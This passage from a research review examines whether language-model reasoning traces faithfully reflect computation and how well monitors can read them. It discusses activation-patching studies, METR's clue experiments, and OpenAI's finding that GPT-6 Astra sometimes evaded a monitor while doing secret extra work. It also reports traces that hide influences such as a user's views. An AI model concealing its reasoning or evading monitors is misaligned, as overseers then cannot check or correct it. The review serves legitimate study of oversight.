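Flat confidence doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful either. In some runs, the researchers added a misleading cue to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. When models trained with reinforcement learning followed the cue, their confidence in the suggested answer was usually high from the start, even if the trace acknowledged it. Traces that acknowledged the cue in these cases seem to be real examples of what nostalgebraist described, in that they accurately report a reason without influencing the answer. In some of the distilled models, by contrast, traces that never mentioned the cue still pushed the model towards the suggested answer.

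Some researchers look for early answers in the model's activations instead of asking the model for them. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model's final answer can be read from its activations much earlier than someone monitoring the text can detect it. That suggests the model writes some of the later text after settling on an answer. It doesn't show that this is true of all the later text, because the activations may contain a leading guess that the model still has to check.

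### Copying internal states from a chain of thought

Another way to look for internal work is to copy part of a model's internal state from a run with reasoning to a run without it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this with two Pythia models on GSM8K in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026). They used sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

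Copying 20 features raised the log-probability of the correct answer in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in the 70-million-parameter one. In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread across many features.

The study provides little evidence about traces, though, because neither model had written one. The "chain of thought" run used a prompt with three worked examples, and the researchers copied features from the prompt's last token, before the model replied. They also measured log-probabilities rather than accuracy, and their largest reported improvement, 4.3, would raise a probability of 0.001% only to about 0.07%.

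The surprising success of random features may also have a technical cause. The paper describes training a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt. If the copying mixed features from the two autoencoders, a feature from one would have no particular counterpart in the other, so choosing the "top" features would mean little.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, saved Llama 3.1 8B's internal states as it wrote its own chains of thought for GSM8K problems. They then asked for a direct answer to the same problem and replaced the state at the end of the prompt with a saved one. The model scored 8.7% with direct answering and 84.6% with a chain of thought. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of the saved states led to the correct answer.

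That last figure counts a problem as solved if any one of roughly 2,700 attempts succeeds (about 170 tokens at 16 layers), so it doesn't show that nearly every trace contains the solution somewhere, even when the trace ends in a wrong answer. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 99.5% of problems.

The success rate of individual attempts is more informative. It was between 18% and 33%, depending on the layer, so a saved state helped much more often than 0.2% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, about a fifth of the replacements still led to the correct answer.

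A saved state often seems to get the model to start reasoning instead of giving it the answer. States from the first quarter of the trace worked 34% of the time, and those from the last quarter 22%. States taken at verbs worked 42% of the time, compared with 19% for those taken at calculated results. If the states carried finished results, those from late in the trace or from calculated results should have worked best. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that states from words such as verbs and names more often led the model to write out correct reasoning, while those from mathematical tokens tended to lead to a short, wrong answer.

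### How much the answer key contributes

Mehrafarin and Konstas built on this method when they raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy to 85%, above its score with a chain of thought. Their procedure for each question had four steps:

1. They saved the model's internal state at every token of its chain of thought, about 185 states per question.
2. They inserted each state into a run with direct answering and recorded the reply.
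3. They compared the replies with the correct answer. States that led to it were "recovering", and the others were "failed". On average, only 17% were recovering.
4. They averaged each group, calculated a direction from the averages, and turned the last state of the direct prompt to point that way before the model replied.

direction = average recovering state − 0.5 × average failed state

Because the direction depends on the correct answer, the labels may have supplied part of what the model appeared to know.

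This is clearest when there are only two possible answers. If the correct answer to a logical expression is "True", the model output "True" after the recovering states and mostly "False" after the failed ones. Subtracting the failed states' average from the recovering states' average therefore gives a direction that favours "True", which could lead the model to output "True" without evaluating the expression.

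The researchers' controls support this explanation. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent on five of the 25 tasks. In "failed average", they turned the state towards the average failed state, and in "shared direction", they used one direction averaged over all the questions in a task.

| Task | Direct | Chain of thought | Own direction | Failed average | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
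| Boolean expressions (two options) | 58 | 84 | 100 | 7 | 54 |
| Detecting sarcasm (two options) | 62 | 71 | 95 | 3 | 72 |
| Movie recommendation | 63 | 53 | 86 | 0 | 56 |
| GSM8K | 9 | 85 | 86 | 6 | 32 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 82 | 1 | 48 |

When turned towards the failed average, Llama got only 7% and 3% right on the two-option questions, where a confused model would still get about half right. Some of its replies may have contained no readable answer, which counts as wrong. If that doesn't explain the low scores, being wrong so consistently requires information about which answer is right, and that information came from the labels.

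The arithmetic tasks are harder to explain this way, because the answer can be any number. Llama wrote short calculations on these tasks, averaging 39 tokens on GSM8K compared with 179 for its ordinary chain of thought. It did about as well as with its ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K, and better on multistep arithmetic. Qwen 2.5 7B did worse than with its ordinary chain of thought, scoring 83% compared with 90% on GSM8K and 74% compared with 89% on multistep arithmetic.

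So the direction shortened the text a lot on these tasks, but the model still did some of the work in the text. The result is closer to the short drafts that Xu and colleagues got with a prompt than to what we would expect from a model that had the answer before it started writing.

The shared direction helps separate the two effects because averaging over hundreds of questions should largely cancel information about any single answer. Over all 25 tasks, the shared direction gave Llama no improvement over direct answering. But it raised Llama's accuracy by 23 points on GSM8K and 48 on multistep arithmetic, about 30% and 73% of the gain from a chain of thought. Qwen also improved on these two tasks. The shared direction may have prompted the models to write out a few steps, which helps on arithmetic but not on most of the other tasks.

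Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a simple model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering.

The comparison with chain of thought is also uneven, because chain of thought had one attempt per question and no help from the answer key. Sampling 185 traces per question and keeping a correct one if there was any would raise its score too, probably by a lot.

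To test how much the labels contribute, researchers could choose a wrong answer for each question and label the states that lead to it as recovering. If the resulting directions made the model give that wrong answer about 85% of the time, the original 85% would be evidence that the method can steer the model to almost any answer, not that the model had already found the right one.

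## When visible reasoning can be relied on

Most people who read a trace can't resample it a hundred times or look inside the model, so they need another way to judge whether the text contributed to the answer. The main proposed test is whether the model could have done the task without the trace. If a model fails both with direct answering and with filler tokens but succeeds with a trace, some of the results it needed must have passed through the text. If it can answer directly, readers can't assume that the answer depended on the text.

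The argument guarantees only that the text carries the necessary information in some form. A person may still be unable to read it, and it may not reveal why the model was doing that work.

### Clues that take work to use

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) tests the proposal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, started from Anthropic's hint experiments, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used a hint without mentioning it. Those hints stated the answer. A model can use such a hint without writing out any reasoning, so METR saw no strong reason to expect the trace to mention it.

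METR therefore wrote 131 clues, many of which take some working out. One is an invented note from a programmer that gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The model has to count the phrase's 54 characters to get 4,056.

The researchers attached these clues to hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only the problems that a model had failed all ten times. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. Multiple-choice questions don't allow that inference. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a second try at 52 science questions it had missed, the model got 16 right without a clue.

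To measure how much a model needed its trace, METR showed it each clue alone and asked for an immediate answer. A clue counted as trivial if the model got it right at least 99% of the time, and as needing a trace if it got it right at most 1% of the time. METR then judged the traces by two standards:

- **Strict:** the trace acknowledges that the model used a clue.
- **Relaxed:** the trace either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step of working it out.

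Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A trace that describes having dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, and later includes adding 7, fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B did not reliably meet the strict standard, even with complex clues. But among 21,272 traces with clues that needed written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and it isn't certain about those. So a reader could nearly always see what the model had calculated, but couldn't always tell that the calculation came from a clue.

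The figure of three in 21,272 depends on OpenAI's o3, which judged the traces first. People then reviewed the traces it failed and found that about 80% were false alarms, but they did not review all the traces it passed. In a separate check of 105 traces, o3 passed 101, and a human rater agreed every time. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% among the traces o3 passed, so the true rate could be well above three in 21,272 and still be low.

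METR also used o3 as a detector, giving it the problem and the trace but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught 99% even when the clue was trivial, probably because a very hard problem needs written reasoning, so an answer without any is suspicious.

A false alarm rate of 3.8% would be a problem in ordinary use. If 10 traces in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would flag nearly all 10, along with about 380 that did not use one.

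METR states several other limits. Using a clue is a strained stand-in for dangerous behaviour, and the prompt pushed models to use the clue by labelling the original problem unsolvable. The traces with and without clues came from different prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Specialists who spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide their reasoning couldn't change the result for hard clues, but nobody trained a model to hide its reasoning. METR also expects traces to reveal much less about simple behaviour, such as taking an applicant's ethnicity into account.

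### Need depends on the model

A task that one model can't do without writing may be easy for another. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in the forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, measured this while repeating an earlier hint experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families. They hid the letter of a wrong answer in small puzzles and calculated:

need = accuracy at decoding the hint with a trace − accuracy when forced to answer at once

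This is the gain from a chain of thought in decoding the hint instead of answering the question. Nearly every model decoded nearly every hint with a chain of thought, so the differences in need come almost entirely from how well models decoded the hints when answering directly.

Most of the models needed a trace for multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost all could solve short logic puzzles without writing out their reasoning, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b depended heavily on doing so. If a model that needs a trace for multiplication and one that doesn't produced identical traces, a reader would have good reason to think the first had used its trace and much less reason to think the second had.

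The need for visible reasoning did not rise steadily with difficulty, but the design of the puzzles may partly explain this. One multiplication hint asks for the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. The product is 133,350 and the remainder is 2, which stands for option C. But 100 is divisible by 4, so only the last two digits of each number matter, and 81 × 50 gives the same remainder. A five-digit version is hardly harder for a model that uses this shortcut. Each hint also had only four possible answers, so a model that is already guessing at the easiest level scores about 25%, and harder levels can't lower its score much.

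Models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently, and how often they left it out had little to do with whether they needed it. Encouragingly, this means traces can be informative on easier tasks as well. But traces written by habit are less secure than traces written from need, because a model could lose the habit in training, as Dhoot and Hao point out. They also note that a model could need its text and still write it in a form that no monitor can read, which their experiments don't test.

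### When there is less to read

One objection to relying on traces is that if a few steps produce most of the gain, the revealing part may also be short, and a reader may miss it. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences. If only one sentence is revealing, a person who reads a random tenth of such a trace will miss it 90% of the time. If ten sentences are revealing, the chance of missing them all is about 35%.

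An automated monitor can read every sentence, so this part of the objection applies mainly to people who skim. The monitor can still misjudge an ambiguous sentence when no surrounding text clarifies it. The other part of the objection is harder to answer. As models improve, they need less text for the same task, and eventually there may be nothing to read.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, here another language model, can tell what a model did from the material the monitor is allowed to see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the monitor had to tell whether a hint had changed Astra's answer, identify the method Astra had used on a problem with few possible solutions, or find signs of cheating on a coding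 task.

The score combines two rates. In its basic form it is:

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor saw only the traces, Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence, including more empty or nearly empty traces. The gap narrowed as traces grew longer and largely closed in three of the test environments.

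In two environments, Astra's traces remained less informative even at the same length. One environment consists of health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced the answer, but the trace gave a seemingly unrelated reason. Astra's final replies here acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the trace would have missed an influence that the reply disclosed.

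The UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. It estimated that Astra fails half the time on problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, and Sol on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

These results support both the proposal and the objection. OpenAI also asked Astra to do extra work in secret. When that work needed long reasoning, a monitor with access to everything Astra wrote and did always noticed it. Astra sometimes avoided detection on tasks that didn't need written reasoning. Reasoning that a model has to write out therefore still seems informative, but Astra has to write it out for fewer tasks. This would also weaken a detector like METR's, because a correct answer to a hard problem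 with no working shown is a warning sign only if the model couldn't have solved the problem directly.

Readability is a separate concern. The institute could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. That is a fair caution about the evasion results, but it doesn't explain the lower scores in the ordinary tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything.

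### Whether longer traces are easier to monitor

In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when the same model wrote more. Training experiments give a more complicated result on whether shortening traces makes them less informative.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models to write less. One method cut off long attempts, another set a target length in the prompt, and a third rewarded answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts. The second method used three target lengths, so there were 15 trained versions across the three models.

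The monitor could still detect when a model had adjusted its advice to suit a user's views. No version scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with traces up to 70% shorter. A single sentence is enough to reveal this kind of influence, and the shortest traces often began by summarising the user's views.

Misleading cues in medical questions were harder to detect when the reasoning traces had been heavily shortened. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less for most shortened versions, but at the smallest target length they fell by more than 0.2 for every model, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62. Some shortened traces no longer mentioned the cue, and others mentioned it only as agreeing with a medical argument.

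These losses depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces than on how many tokens the traces contained. One version of Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and one version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.83, although the Olmo traces were longer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) likewise found that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, although its traces were shorter. A short trace from a model that normally writes short traces may therefore be more informative than a longer one from a model trained to shorten its traces.

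Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured whether a trace helps other models predict what its author will do on similar questions. They call this faithfulness, though it is narrower than an accurate account of the computation:

predictive gain = (prediction accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A trace's predictive gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that it achieves, so a rise from 60% to 76% is a gain of 40%. Predictive gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions, mainly because the models had become less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B, for example, predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and named glucose in its traces. After training with the middle target length, it still presented high glucose as the main risk in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its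 predictive gain on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

So a trace can identify the factor that a model relies on most and still be a poor guide to the next case. Even a reader who understands the explanation may predict wrongly, because the model doesn't apply it every time.

### Reading one trace

The trace in which a 14B model counts the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666 shows how much a reader can conclude from the tests. Bogdan and colleagues divide it into numbered sentences, and the main steps are:

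| Sentences | What the text does |
|---|---|
| 6–12 | Multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, then decides to recheck |
| 13–19 | Decides to convert the number to decimal and sets up the formula |
| 20–33 | Calculates the decimal value, 419,430 |
| 34–41 | Works out that 419,430 has 19 binary digits |
| 42–45 | Notices that 19 conflicts with 20 |
| 46–62 | Checks both calculations |
| 65–66 | Returns to the conflict and explains that leading zeros don't count |

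Sentence 13, the decision to convert the number, is the clearest case of an influential step. A reader can conclude that it helped the attempt succeed, but not that the model made the decision for a reason stated in the text or that no other method would have worked. For example, subtracting the one leading zero from 20 gives the same answer in one step.

The test may also understate the importance of sentence 13. If the researchers replace it, the model might still convert the number a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by measuring a sentence's importance only in traces where its content never reappears.

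The calculation in sentences 20 to 33 would probably look unimportant under resampling, like the steps of 3773 × 6821, but the model may still need it. To find out, a researcher could ask the model for the decimal value of 66666 directly. If it nearly always failed, it very likely got 419,430 from the written steps. The researcher could also change a digit partway through the calculation and check whether the error carries forward.

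Sentences 6 to 12 lower the chance of success, so the model seems to reason from its own mistake. But the wrong answer also seems to have prompted the later checks. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to sentence 12, the later sentences about the conflict between 19 and 20 were among those most affected, though the comparison with *ReasoningFlow* is a reason not to rely too much on this method.

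The same method links the check that begins at sentence 46 to the value in sentence 32. The check confirmed 419,430, so removing the check would probably show little. A better test would be to put a wrong decimal value in sentence 32 and let the model continue. A reader could put some trust in similar checks by this model if the check usually caught the error, but very little in the words "let me verify" if it usually approved the wrong value.

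Sentence 66 contains the best explanation in the trace, that the leading zero doesn't count. This is correct, and it is enough for a reader who only wants to understand the mathematics. But the model had already reached 19 by converting the number to decimal, and it wrote this explanation afterwards to account for its earlier mistake. A reader who took sentence 66 as the model's method would be wrong about how the model reached its answer, even though the answer is right.
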